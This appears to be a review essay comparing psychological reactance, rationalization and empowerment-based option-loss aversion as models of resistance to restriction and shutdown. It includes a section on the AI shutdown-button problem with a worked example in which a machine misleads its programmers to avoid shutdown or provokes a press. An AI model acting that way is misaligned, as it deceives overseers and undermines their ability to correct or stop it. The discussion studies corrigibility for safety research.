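# Psychological reactance and option-loss aversion as models of resistance to restriction and shutdown

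## Three things a restricted agent might be resisting

Psychological reactance is the motive to restore a specific freedom that a person believes they have and sees threatened or removed. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed it in 1966, partly to explain why children sometimes do the opposite of what adults tell them. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005 in research on artificial agents, measures how many different futures an agent's actions can bring about. A machine that maximizes empowerment avoids situations that leave few futures within reach. Both ideas predict pushback when somebody takes options away, so both can serve as models of why a person or a machine might resist confinement, correction or shutdown.

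Reactance and option-loss aversion may not be models of the same thing. Suppose Anna is reading in a room with one door, and she believes she can leave whenever she likes. In one case, a guard locks the door. In another, a storm warps the frame and the door jams. In a third, the door opens freely. A guard in the corridor has the key and could lock it at any moment, but he never does.

The guard who locks the door and the storm both stop Anna from walking out of the room. If she minded only that loss, she would mind both equally, so any extra anger at the guard must be about the guard. The guard who has not used his key leaves her free to come and go all afternoon. If he still bothers her, she is objecting to his power over the door.

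If the guard locks the door and at the same moment opens a hatch into a large garden with six gates, Anna loses an option but has more places to go than before. She is worse off if she wanted to use that door, but better off if all that counts is the number of places she can reach. So a restricted agent might be resisting the loss of a particular option, having fewer options overall, or control as such, which means being subject to another agent's power to decide, whether or not this removes any options.

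### Where reactance and empowerment fit

According to *New Directions in Reactance Research*, reactance theory holds that people see themselves as having specific freedoms, not that they think themselves free in every situation of daily life. A freedom in this sense is a particular behaviour or opinion that a person knows of and believes they can choose, now or later. For example, Anna may see leaving by the door as one of her freedoms, but blocking a hidden staircase she has never heard of cannot arouse reactance in her.

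Under reactance theory, a threat to freedom doesn't have to come from another person, so a storm can count. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (2015), a review by Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, lists three sources of such threats: other people's attempts at influence, impersonal circumstances that happen to create a barrier, and a person's own choices, since picking one alternative means giving up the rest. Yet the review introduces reactance as something that leads people to resist the social influence of others.

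Empowerment concerns an agent's whole stock of options. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) observe that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and can tell this without working out how their lives would go in each case. Most would also rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned. They suggest that all these preferences are for being prepared, which empowerment measures without reference to any particular goal. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) explains that in a world without chance, an agent maximizing empowerment moves to wherever it can reach the most future states within a preset number of actions. It would therefore give up one option if doing so let it reach more states.

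The measure depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it; *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) classes it as "potential influence". A locked door therefore lowers the score even for an agent that planned to stay inside all day. The agent must also be able to sense the difference its actions make. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) measures the link from actions to the part of the future that the agent senses, which may not be all of it. A garden that the agent's sensors could not tell apart from the room would add nothing to the score.

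Political philosophers have long discussed cases like the guard who has a key but doesn't use it. In a standard version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a generally well-meaning master has a protected right to treat a group of slaves more or less as he pleases. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that a dominated person is unfree even if nobody interferes with them. Jonah Goldwater replies that these supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference, once the scope of interference is understood correctly.

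A guard who would lock the door if Anna sang too loudly has already taken away one of her options, which is to sing loudly and then leave. To separate the effect of control from the effect of losing options, we would need a guard who could lock the door but wouldn't, whatever Anna did. Few real guards are like that, so control is hard to observe on its own.

Economists have tried anyway. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, distinguish freedom, which is control over one's own life, from power, which is control over someone else's, and from interference, which is exposure to someone else's control. Their definition of interference turns on preferences: a person experiences it when their outcome depends on what another person happens to prefer. By that test the idle key counts as interference, provided that a guard with different tastes would have used it. (Pettit would call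 the same case one of domination without interference, so the word needs watching.)

When Neri and Rommeswinkel had people bid for the right to make a decision, dislike of interference explained the bids best. By contrast, *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), with subjects in France and Japan, found self-reliance to be the only significant motive, with no significant role for independence from others. Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay*, found that most subjects would not pay to reduce other people's interference in their pay when doing so brought no other benefit. People may well resist control for its own sake, but their resistance to guards does not show that they do.

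### Losses, states and rewards

Whether Anna has lost anything depends on her reference point, the level, often the status quo, from which she counts outcomes as gains or losses. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) built a theory of consumer choice on this tendency and observed that changing the reference point often reverses people's preferences. If Anna has always been able to leave, she loses something when the door locks, but someone who has lived in the locked room since birth has lost nothing, even though the two now have the same options.

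Option-loss aversion is a narrower idea. It is the willingness to pay more to keep an option from disappearing than the option is worth in use. Suppose being able to go outside is worth at most two euros to Anna, counting every chance that she will want to later. If she would pay five euros to keep the door from locking, the other three are due to option-loss aversion.

Empowerment, by contrast, depends only on the agent's present state and what can follow from it, with no reference point. An agent that has just been confined therefore scores the same as one that has always been confined in the same way.

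The term "state" comes from the standard way of describing machines that learn by trial and error. The agent is whatever makes the decisions. At each time step, its surroundings are in some state, which includes everything about the past that still matters for what happens next. In Anna's case, this includes where she is, whether the bolt is across and whether the guard is awake. The agent takes an action, such as pushing the door or turning a page, and the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the odds of each action, in every state. After each step, the agent receives a number called the reward. Its only task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, so designers use reward to specify a goal.

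An absorbing state is one that no action can leave. Anna's locked room is not quite one, since she can still get up from the chair and go to the window. Permanent shutdown is the usual example, though a pause followed by a restart does not qualify. *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, treats the end of any episode, such as a finished game, as entry into an absorbing state where every later reward is zero. Whether a reward maximizer avoids or seeks its own ending therefore depends on the rewards it would otherwise have received. Ending early is worse for an agent that would have gained a point at each step and better for one that would have lost a point.

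### The shutdown button

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let its overseers correct, change or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask that a corrigible agent at least tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off, and that it not deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

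They study the idea in miniature. A machine has a shutdown button. Its programmers have written down a first attempt at its goal as a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better), and they do not fully trust what they wrote. They also have a utility function that favours shutting down. The machine acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The shutdown-button problem is to combine the two functions into one, such that a machine maximizing the result

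- shuts down if the programmers press the button,
- does not try to prevent the press,
- does not try to bring the press about,
- builds other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too, and
- otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

The obvious combination counts the ordinary goal if nobody presses the button and the shutdown goal if somebody does. It runs into trouble, and some invented numbers show why. Say the machine expects 10 units of utility from its ordinary task, and left to themselves the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. For a cost of 1 unit the machine can mislead them and cut that probability to 0.1. Let *c* be the utility it gets from shutting down on command. Then

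- leaving the programmers alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *c*, and
- misleading them is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *c*.

The machine does better by misleading the programmers whenever *c* is below 7.75. Raising *c* can remove that incentive but create the opposite one. Suppose the machine can also give up 1 unit to raise the probability of a press to 0.9. Once *c* exceeds 10.25, it does best by getting itself switched off, if necessary by alarming the programmers on purpose. Between the two thresholds it leaves the button alone. The fewer units manipulation takes, the narrower this band, and if it takes none, the band shrinks to the single value 10, where the machine is indifferent between a press and no press. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both failures. They start with indifference when looking for a repair, and in 2015 they knew of no proposal that met all five requirements.

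This machine's utility function has no term for options or for the programmers' authority. The machine works against the button because it would achieve less of its ordinary goal if the button were pressed. This is instrumental option preservation, which means keeping options open because they help with some other goal. An empowerment maximizer has no other goal, so having fewer reachable futures is itself the loss.

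### What counts as resistance

Resistance can be a feeling, a change in how much somebody values something, or an action, and research on people covers all three. Anna's irritation is resistance of the first kind, even if she never leaves her chair, and misleading the programmers is resistance of the third. Steindl and colleagues report that people under threat tend to feel uncomfortable, hostile and angry. They may also rate the forbidden option more highly and the imposed one less, or think worse of whoever imposed it. They may do the forbidden thing anyway, or try to force the other person to withdraw the threat.

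Much of this research, however, measures reactance by questionnaire. The Hong Psychological Reactance Scale treats proneness to reactance as a personality trait. In the version in *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media*, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me." The Salzburger State Reactance Scale measures a person's reaction to a particular threat. *Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters* describes it as covering the experience of reactance, negative attitudes and aggressive intentions, the last of which is the closest it comes to measuring conduct.

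In the work on machines, neither Thornley's framework nor empowerment involves a feeling. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives an agent three possible actions: leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. An agent is "shutdown-averse" in a given situation if it would reliably try to prevent a press. The argument is the same if saying a machine "wants" something only means that it "acts like it wants" it. Empowerment adds a valuation by assigning every state a score.

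An agent can also assign shutdown a low value without acting to prevent it. Salge and colleagues equate an empowerment of zero with the agent's death, but a machine that scores shutdown low will not resist it if it cannot affect the switch. Thornley makes a similar point about MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero cannot interfere with its own shutdown, so any preferences it has make no difference to whether it shuts down. An angry questionnaire answer and a disabled off-switch are therefore poor evidence for a common mechanism. A better basis for comparison is how much each agent gives up to avoid the restriction, since a person can give up money to keep a door open and a machine can give up some progress toward its goal to keep a button unpressed.

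A person in a state of reactance, or a machine that maximizes empowerment, might resist control as such, or only the loss of options that usually comes with it. Which of these it resists matters for corrigibility. If the agent resists losing options, a designer might win its cooperation by changing which options oversight removes, or how the agent counts them. If it resists control as such, these changes will not help, because an overseer with a working shutdown button has power over the agent even when nobody presses it.

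## How a threat to a freedom produces reactance

Psychologists usually describe Brehm's theory as a sequence of four steps. First, a person believes they have a freedom. Second, something threatens or removes it. Third, the person becomes motivated to get it back, and this motive is reactance. Fourth, the person tries to restore the freedom or finds a substitute for doing so. *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on the theory (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), adds that people can experience reactance even though they do not always want to be free.

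### Knowing about an option and feeling able to use it

Anna had never heard of the hidden staircase, so it was not a freedom for her. She must know about an option and also feel capable of taking it. She can see a fifth-floor window but doesn't believe she could leave that way, so a guard who boards it up doesn't threaten a freedom. If she believed she could climb down safely, boarding up the window would threaten a freedom even if the climb would kill her, because a freedom depends on what she believes she can do.

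*Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) explains that, by definition, a freedom can be threatened only if the person perceives that they have it. Someone who never expected an option therefore feels no reactance when it is missing. The theory predicts that Anna will feel reactance when the guard locks the door, but that someone who has lived in the locked room since birth will not.

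Experimenters have to give people a freedom before they can threaten it. In *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, Sensenig and Brehm (1968) note that reactance requires a real or implied reduction in freedom, and that a restriction alone is not enough. They therefore led their subjects to think they might influence a decision, then had someone else make it without asking them.

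A freedom is eliminated when a person can't exercise it at all, as under an outright ban, and threatened when it only becomes harder to exercise. Besides orders and prohibitions, threats can include a favour that the recipient feels pressed to return, or taking a public position, which makes it awkward to hold a different one later. People may also experience reactance when they watch somebody else lose a freedom. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the bodily response is then delayed, whereas a direct threat produces one immediately.

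### The note about the essay

Sensenig and Brehm's experiment shows the whole sequence. They recruited 99 women from introductory psychology classes at Duke University and analysed the answers of 90. Each woman rated her agreement with 15 opinion statements on a 31-point scale. The experimenter then told the women, who came in pairs, that they would write short essays on five of the issues. On at least the first, both members of a pair would have to argue the same side. One of them would choose the side, and she could ask for the other's preference first. The two drew slips to decide who would choose, but the draw was rigged so that each woman thought the other had won.

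Each then received a forged note about the first issue, whether the government should stop giving federal aid to church-run schools. The note always named the side the reader already favoured. In the control group, the note expressed a preference and asked whether that was all right. In the other two groups, it said "I've decided we will both agree with this", or "disagree" if that was the reader's own view. One of these two groups expected the other woman to decide only the first essay, and the second expected her to decide all five. Before writing, everyone marked the 31-point scale again. A positive change in the results means a move further toward the side named in the note.

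| Wording of the note | Essays the other woman would decide | Average change | Share who moved away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite preference | Five | +1.37 | 30% |
| Announced decision | One | −0.27 | 43% |
| Announced decision | Five | −4.17 | 63% |

The women in the last group moved away from their own opinion after someone ordered them to defend it. Their change differed reliably from the change in each of the other two groups. The small difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance.

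Dislike of the woman who wrote the curt note does not seem to explain the shift. When the women rated her a few minutes later on another 31-point scale, the group averages ranged only from 21.4 to 22.9, and the differences were not significant. Displaced anger would explain only part of the result. Women who were angry and could not retaliate might have taken it out on the church schools, which would fit those who had favoured federal aid and now moved toward cutting it. But those who had wanted to cut the aid moved toward keeping it. The women who had favoured aid moved further (5.4 points against 2.8), but with only 16 of them and 14 in the other set, the difference was well within chance.

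Readers of the polite note knew, as the last group did, that the other woman would have the final say on all five essays, yet on average they moved slightly toward her position. So her power to decide did not produce the effect by itself, and the effect appeared only when she announced a decision without asking. The comparison doesn't fully isolate control, though, because the polite note also made its readers think she was more likely to ask their opinion on later essays, so they may have felt that they still had a say.

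### What makes reactance stronger

The difference between the two groups that received the same curt note supports the theory's prediction that reactance grows with the share of a person's freedoms under threat. Other evidence for this prediction is thin. Brehm and Sensenig had tested it in 1966 with people choosing between sets of pictures. A note telling them which set to choose made them less likely to choose it, but expecting further notes made no significant difference. The two researchers thought their manipulation had been too weak, and designed the essay experiment to strengthen it. A master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, *The effect of implied threats to behavioural freedoms*, later reused the essay procedure, but its main analysis did not support the prediction. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one other early study in favour and one against, and describe later research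 as sparse.

Brehm also expected people to react more strongly when nothing else could meet the same need. Taking a loaf of bread from someone with no other food should arouse more reactance than taking it from someone with plenty. Rosenberg and colleagues say this prediction has also had little testing, but a well-known experiment with two-year-olds is relevant to it. Sharon Brehm and Weinraub (1977) placed a toy behind a barrier that was either high or low, and paired it with another toy that was either similar or different. According to the psychologist Stephen Worchel's encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory*, children became more likely to choose the toy behind the barrier when the barrier was high and the other toy was different.

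Worchel presents the different toy as a way of making the blocked one more important. The result could equally be due to the lack of a substitute, since only the similar toy could replace the blocked one, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. It does count against the more sceptical explanation that toddlers simply find a tall barrier interesting, because the barrier should then have attracted them whichever toy came with it. If this was reactance, a physical barrier was enough to produce it, without anybody telling the children what to do.

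A central claim of the theory is that reactance rises with the importance of the threatened freedom. Some of the newer evidence is indirect. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives*, a press release about a meta-analysis by two of the university's researchers, reports more reactance to messages about repeated, habitual behaviour than to those about other behaviour. The university's explanation is that people are more protective of freedoms they use regularly. That is plausible, but habits also differ from one-off choices in other ways, such as how hard they are to change.

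Severity is by far the best tested of these factors. In the standard experiment, two groups read the same advice, one with words like "must" and "should" and the other with words like "perhaps" and "maybe". In many such experiments, the forceful version produced more reactance. The reader's state of mind also matters. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message produced the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, controlling and supportive messages produced about the same amount.

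### Four ways of responding

The most obvious response to a threat is to do what was forbidden or refuse what was demanded. This is called direct restoration. When it makes a message produce the opposite of its intended effect, psychologists call the result a boomerang effect. Worchel and Brehm showed this effect on opinions in 1970. Their audience was more likely to adopt a position when the speaker had explicitly told them that they could not. In an earlier study by Hammock and Brehm, children were led to believe that they could choose among several candy bars. When the experimenter said that they should not choose a particular bar, the children chose that one.

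As an example from outside the laboratory, Rosenberg and colleagues cite underage American college students, who drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. This was not a controlled experiment, and other changes at the time may have contributed. In an experiment, Bensley and Wu (1991) found that strongly worded messages against alcohol raised college students' consumption more than mildly worded ones did.

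When people cannot restore a freedom directly, or it would be unwise to try, they may restore it indirectly. They can encourage someone else to do what they are forbidden to do, or watch others do it. They can also exercise a related freedom. In one example from Reynolds-Tylus, a person who hears a warning against binge drinking turns to cigarettes or marijuana instead. Anna, locked in, might smoke despite the no-smoking sign.

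Anna can express hostility to the source of the threat by calling the guard a petty tyrant. This may relieve her feelings, but it doesn't open the lock. She may also start to like the lost option more. In *The attractiveness of an eliminated choice alternative*, Brehm, Stires and colleagues (1966) withdrew one record from a set that people expected to choose from, and that record became more attractive.

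Scarcity could also explain that result. A record that nobody can have is scarce, and scarcity may raise an object's value whether or not anybody has lost a freedom. *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value* (1975) cites the findings of Brehm's group alongside an experiment by Fromkin and colleagues, in which people valued nylon stockings more when they were scarce than when they were plentiful. Comparing people who expected to choose a record with people who expected to be assigned one would separate the two explanations. Only the first group has a freedom to lose, so only that group should show reactance, while scarcity should affect both.

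Reynolds-Tylus counts disparaging the source and liking the lost option more as forms of indirect restoration, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues treat them separately. In both schemes, only direct restoration interferes with the restriction, so an overseer has more reason to worry about it than about complaints or a stronger desire for the lost option. If every attempt to restore the freedom fails, the person may lose the motive to restore it and feel defeated.

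### Can anyone measure it?

In 1981, Jack and Sharon Brehm described reactance as a hypothetical variable and wrote, "We cannot measure reactance directly". They argued that researchers can still predict a range of behaviour by assuming that it exists, such as a boomerang effect or a rise in liking for a forbidden option.

This left the theory open to circular reasoning. Researchers could attribute a campaign's failure to reactance when their only evidence of reactance was the failure itself. Reynolds-Tylus writes that this became too common.

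Dillard and Shen (2005), who study communication, set out to measure the state itself. They ran two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking, and in each they varied how strongly the message threatened the reader's freedom. Readers rated from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message had made them. They also wrote down whatever they had been thinking as they read. Coders removed the expressions of emotion and the irrelevant thoughts, then counted the negative thoughts that remained. Dillard and Shen used these data to compare four models of what happens between the threat and the reader's attitude:

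- reactance consists only of arguing back,
- it consists only of anger,
- it consists of both, and each has its own separate effect, or
- anger and negative thoughts are so intertwined that their effects cannot be told apart.

The last two are easy to confuse. If the effects are separate, then

attitude = *a* × anger + *b* × negative thoughts + other influences,

and someone who calmed the readers down would still have to deal with their counter-arguments. In the intertwined model there is a single hidden quantity, *R*, and

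anger = *p* × *R* + noise,
negative thoughts = *q* × *R* + noise,
attitude = *c* × *R* + other influences.

In the intertwined model, anger and negative thoughts are both signs of reactance, and reactance changes the attitude. This model fitted best for both topics, and the two signs contributed about equally. Rains and Turner (2007) added a fifth model, in which anger comes first and leads to counter-arguing, but the intertwined model still fitted better. Rains (2013) pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants and also found that the intertwined model fitted best.

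People can be angry at a message for reasons unrelated to freedom, such as bad grammar or an ugly font. Researchers therefore also ask whether readers felt a threat, for instance whether they agree that the message "tried to make a decision for me". The theory predicts that the perceived threat comes first and that anger and negative thoughts follow. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) tested this sequence in a web experiment with 955 people and found that it did better than the theoretical alternatives.

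This evidence does not fully settle whether the questionnaires measure what Brehm meant by reactance, which is a motive to restore a particular freedom. The anger items do not mention freedom, and a person's list of negative thoughts about a message may not include any wish to regain an option. Anna could be furious with the guard without wanting to go out, or she could want to go out and calmly pick the lock. The intertwined model was the best of the five, but all five drew on the same two components, anger and negative thoughts, so its success cannot show that these are the right ones.

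The ten-item Salzburg scale asks about aggressive intentions. Its developers also recorded heart rate while people faced legitimate or illegitimate threats, and concluded that reactance combines an immediate bodily response with a slower, more deliberate one. Questionnaires that measure proneness to reactance have weaker support. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an analysis of the Hong scale in which its single underlying factor explained little of the variation in people's answers. They also cite critics who suspect that such scales may measure only emotion.

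### How big the effects are

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025), a meta-analysis, combined 146 effect sizes from 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. More threatening language was associated with more anger (a correlation of 0.21), more negative thoughts (0.17) and more reactance overall (0.20). Whether a message stressed potential gains or losses made no significant difference. Anger and negative thoughts were in turn associated with less persuasion (correlations of −0.23 and −0.18).

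These numbers are modest. A correlation of 0.20 means that the wording accounts for about 4% of the variation in reactance. If the groups are of equal size and the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the forceful message will be more reactant than a randomly chosen reader of the mild message about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

If forceful language affects persuasion only by making people angry, its effect is even smaller. The implied correlation between forceful language and persuasion is 0.21 × −0.23, or about −0.05, which would account for less than a quarter of 1% of the variation in persuasion. Forceful language may well affect persuasion in other ways, some of them helpful, such as by being clear, so this is not an estimate of its total effect. But it suggests that reactance rarely decides whether a health message works.

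The correlations also do not show a boomerang effect, although the university's press release describes audiences driven to do the exact opposite of what the message asks. A negative correlation between anger and persuasion can arise when angry readers are merely persuaded less. In 1968, Sensenig and Brehm expected that reactance would often weaken a message's influence without reversing it.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 samples totaling 10,658 people and found results broadly in line with the theory, though they varied significantly between studies. The type of sample and the participants' age and gender accounted for some of the variation. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on this work, describes the link from reactance to persuasion as consistent but relatively weak. Adding more threatening features to a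 message did not predict a stronger reaction, which fits poorly with the idea that reactance rises steadily with the severity of the threat.

A threat to a freedom can produce little reactance. In the organ donation experiment reported in *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, 1,350 people read one of four messages about an opt-out donor system. Among those whose message stressed gains, forceful wording raised the average rating of threat to freedom from 2.03 to 2.25. Average anger barely changed, from 1.81 with mild wording to 1.82 with forceful wording, and counter-arguing fell very slightly, so these readers seem to have noticed the pressure a little without minding it.

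The link looks stronger when researchers measure the threat people report rather than relying on the wording they read. In *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of persuasive images, the standardized coefficients from perceived threat to reactance ranged from 0.38 to 0.49. Part of the gap must arise because the same words threaten some readers and not others, as the theory would predict. But the same person reports both threat and reactance, and someone already irritated by an image may be more likely to call it a threat, so the higher figures probably overstate how strongly threat produces reactance.

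All these figures also concern messages. People who read a leaflet ordering them to floss can still choose not to, so the correlations describe reactions to mild threats that leave the freedom intact. They give little idea of how strongly people react when someone actually takes a freedom away.

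## Why people often stop resisting a restriction that is certain

People often resent a law that bans something less than a leaflet that says "you must", even though the law takes away more. This is particularly likely if they are sure the law is coming. Psychologists use the word rationalization for the habit of coming to see the good side of whatever one is stuck with. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, pointed out that research on this habit and research on reactance give opposite predictions about a new restriction. Under rationalization, smokers who face a ban should decide that smoking matters less than they had thought, while under reactance they should decide that it matters more.

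They proposed that people rationalize a restriction when it is absolute (complete, certain and permanent) and react against it when it is not. Of these three properties, their two experiments varied only certainty.

### A speed limit and a phone ban

The first experiment had 76 undergraduates in three groups of about 25. All read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety, and the control group read nothing else. The other two groups also read that their government had decided to lower the limits. One learned that the law would definitely come into effect, and the other that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

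Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the control group did (p = 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time). Students who thought the law might still fail viewed them less favourably, but p was 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Both effects were stronger among frequent drivers (p = 0.02 for each), and neither appeared among students who seldom drove. This pattern is consistent with students responding to a loss of their own. But a sample of 76 contains few frequent drivers, and the size of these effects is very uncertain.

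Readers may instead have concluded that a law sure to pass was a good law, since its certainty suggested that nobody objected to it. To test this, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 US residents about a ban on using a phone while driving, and told half of them that the ban was planned in India. If certainty only makes a ban sound sensible, it should do so for an Indian ban too. Some participants read that the ban was definite, some that there was a quite small chance officials would vote it down, and some that there was a reasonable chance. A control group read only about the dangers of using a phone while driving. All participants rated how important doing so was to them and how much it would bother them if they couldn't.

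The news about India made no significant difference. Among people reading about the United States, those who expected a definite ban valued phone use less than the control group (p = 0.02). Those who thought the ban might fail valued phone use more, whether the chance of failure was small (p = 0.04) or reasonable (p = 0.001). These two groups did not differ reliably, but with only about 32 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

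The government had the same authority over drivers whether its ban was definite or only likely, so dislike of that authority cannot by itself explain why people objected to the likely ban but accepted the definite one.

People gave these opinions minutes after reading about a law, before they had lost anything. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that certainty always has this effect. They suggest that if the American government announced that it would arrange all marriages, people might find the rule too sudden or abhorrent to rationalize.

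### Giving up, or no longer wanting it

Anna might stop trying the locked door because she is sure it won't open, or because she has decided that the room is comfortable and the weather is bad anyway. She looks just as calm in both cases, but if the guard drops his key within her reach, she will pick it up only if she still wants to go out.

The phone experiment is evidence for a loss of desire, because people facing a definite ban said that the freedom mattered less to them. The speed-limit experiment shows greater acceptance of the rule, a related but different effect, since a driver can support a limit and still love driving fast. Neither experiment shows that people stopped acting because action was pointless, since participants only filled in a form.

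In Laurin's own explanation, hopelessness comes first and the loss of desire follows from it. She says in *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, an Association for Psychological Science news item on the experiments, that with a fixed restriction "there's really no point in hitting my head against the wall", but if there is a chance of beating it, wanting the thing more motivates a person to fight. The experiments manipulated certainty and measured desire, but they did not measure the hopelessness that is supposed to connect them.

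If she is right, desire should return once the restriction stops looking certain. Laurin and colleagues suggest that this happened in the Arab uprisings of 2011, when people who had rationalized regimes that seemed permanent saw a similar regime fall. This is a reasonable guess, but neither experiment tested what happens when a ban that people thought definite becomes uncertain again.

### Protest, then helplessness

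In an older account, published by Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm in 1975, people resist before they give up. As *Targets' Coping Responses to Workplace Bullying* summarizes it, a person who expects to control an important outcome first responds to a threat with reactance. If repeated efforts fail, the person learns that they can't control the situation and stops trying.

Wortman and Brehm were combining reactance with learned helplessness, a theory that grew out of experiments in which dogs received electric shocks they could not escape. Many of these dogs later had to be dragged to safety even when escape was possible. *From helplessness to controllability*, a review of this research, explains what the animals are supposed to have learned by comparing two probabilities. An outcome is uncontrollable if, for every action available,

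P(outcome, given the action) = P(outcome, without the action).

After an hour of pushing, Anna would learn that the door stays shut whether she pushes or not. She would still want to leave, but she would stop because she believed pushing was useless. If the guard then quietly unlocked the door, she might never find out. The people in Laurin and colleagues' experiments had not tried anything and failed, so this kind of helplessness cannot explain why they changed their minds.

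The evidence that anger and protest come before passivity is mixed. Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982), in *Changing the World and Changing the Self*, reviewed studies in which this order was typical, but they called the evidence "far from clear-cut" and suspected that people often go back and forth. The sociologist Peggy Thoits also describes the experimental findings on uncontrollable stress as inconsistent.

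Rothbaum and colleagues also doubted that passive people have given up on control. They suggested that people who cannot change the world may try to fit in with it, and called this secondary control. Someone might lower their hopes to avoid disappointment, or identify with a powerful person and feel that they share in that person's power. If Anna starts to admire the guard, an observer could easily mistake this for helplessness, although it is closer to rationalization. So an observer cannot tell from passivity alone whether someone has given up on an option or stopped wanting it.

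### Effort rises until it looks useless

Brehm later developed a general theory of effort, which Brehm and Self (1989) set out in *The Intensity of Motivation*. The idea is that people don't waste effort. They put in what a task demands, as long as success seems possible and the goal is worth the trouble. If *d* is the effort needed to win back a freedom and *m* is the most effort the freedom is worth, then

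effort = *d* if success seems possible and *d* is no greater than *m*,
effort = 0 otherwise.

Suppose Anna would work for up to ten minutes to go out. She will spend two minutes on a slightly stuck door and nine on a badly stuck one, but none on a door that would take eleven or one that is welded shut. She wants to go out just as much in every case, so on this theory she doesn't try because trying is pointless, not because she has lost the desire.

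*Rebels for a reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) applies the theory to reactance, which means reactance should be lowest when restoring the freedom is either very easy or impossible. This fits a 1988 study by Mikulincer, cited in *Don't Tread on Me*, in which people were more motivated to restore a freedom when doing so seemed moderately difficult than when it seemed impossible.

Schumpe and Leander think the theory also helps to explain the 2012 experiments, but it accounts for only half of the result. It can explain why people didn't resist a definite ban. But the control group had no ban to resist either, so the theory gives no reason to expect the two groups to differ, and people facing a definite ban valued phone use *less* than the control group did. Some further process must have lowered the value. The phone experiment also didn't show the predicted rise in resistance with difficulty.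 A ban with a small chance of failing is harder to stop than one with a reasonable chance, so it should have led to more resistance as long as people thought it worth resisting. It didn't, although the participants were rating how much they cared, not how hard they would fight.

### Before and after a law takes effect

Real laws let researchers study people who will have to live with the restriction. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, surveyed people just before and just after a change they knew was coming. In San Francisco, people surveyed after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect were more positive about it than those surveyed shortly before.

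The second survey followed 248 smokers in Ontario, where a new law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Everyone first estimated how much of their smoking they did in such places. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, those who answered again just before the law took effect gave much the same estimates, while those who answered just afterwards lowered their estimates of how much they had smoked there. Revising their account of the past made the loss seem smaller, which is rationalization rather than a judgment that protest is useless.

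In a third survey, Laurin asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump's presidency before and after his inauguration in January 2017. Attitudes became more favourable once he took office, even among people who had preferred another candidate. The shift did not depend on whether people said they had learned something new about him, which counts against the explanation that events had turned out better than they feared. But having a president one dislikes is not the loss of a particular freedom, so this survey is more relevant to rationalization than to reactance.

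In each case people had good reason to expect the change before it came, yet they rationalized it more once it arrived. Certainty about the future therefore seems to explain only part of the rationalization. Laurin proposes that people rationalize what feels real to them, and that a law feels more real once it takes effect.

Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, found a similar drop on a larger scale, using a survey of 49,674 people in 26 European countries carried out in 2005 and again in 2006. Belgium, Scotland and Spain introduced workplace smoking bans between the two rounds. Faunalytics' summary of the research, *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*, reports that average opposition fell by 17% in Scotland and 6% in Belgium but not significantly in Spain. Spain's ban was only partial,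 and the researchers speculate that this prolonged the debate.

In one of six experiments, 244 people in the United Kingdom read about a vaccine mandate that was either a year away or already a year old. The existing mandate made people less angry at the government than the planned one, whatever they thought of vaccination in general. A planned speed limit on German motorways also provoked more anger than an existing one, though the gap was smaller.

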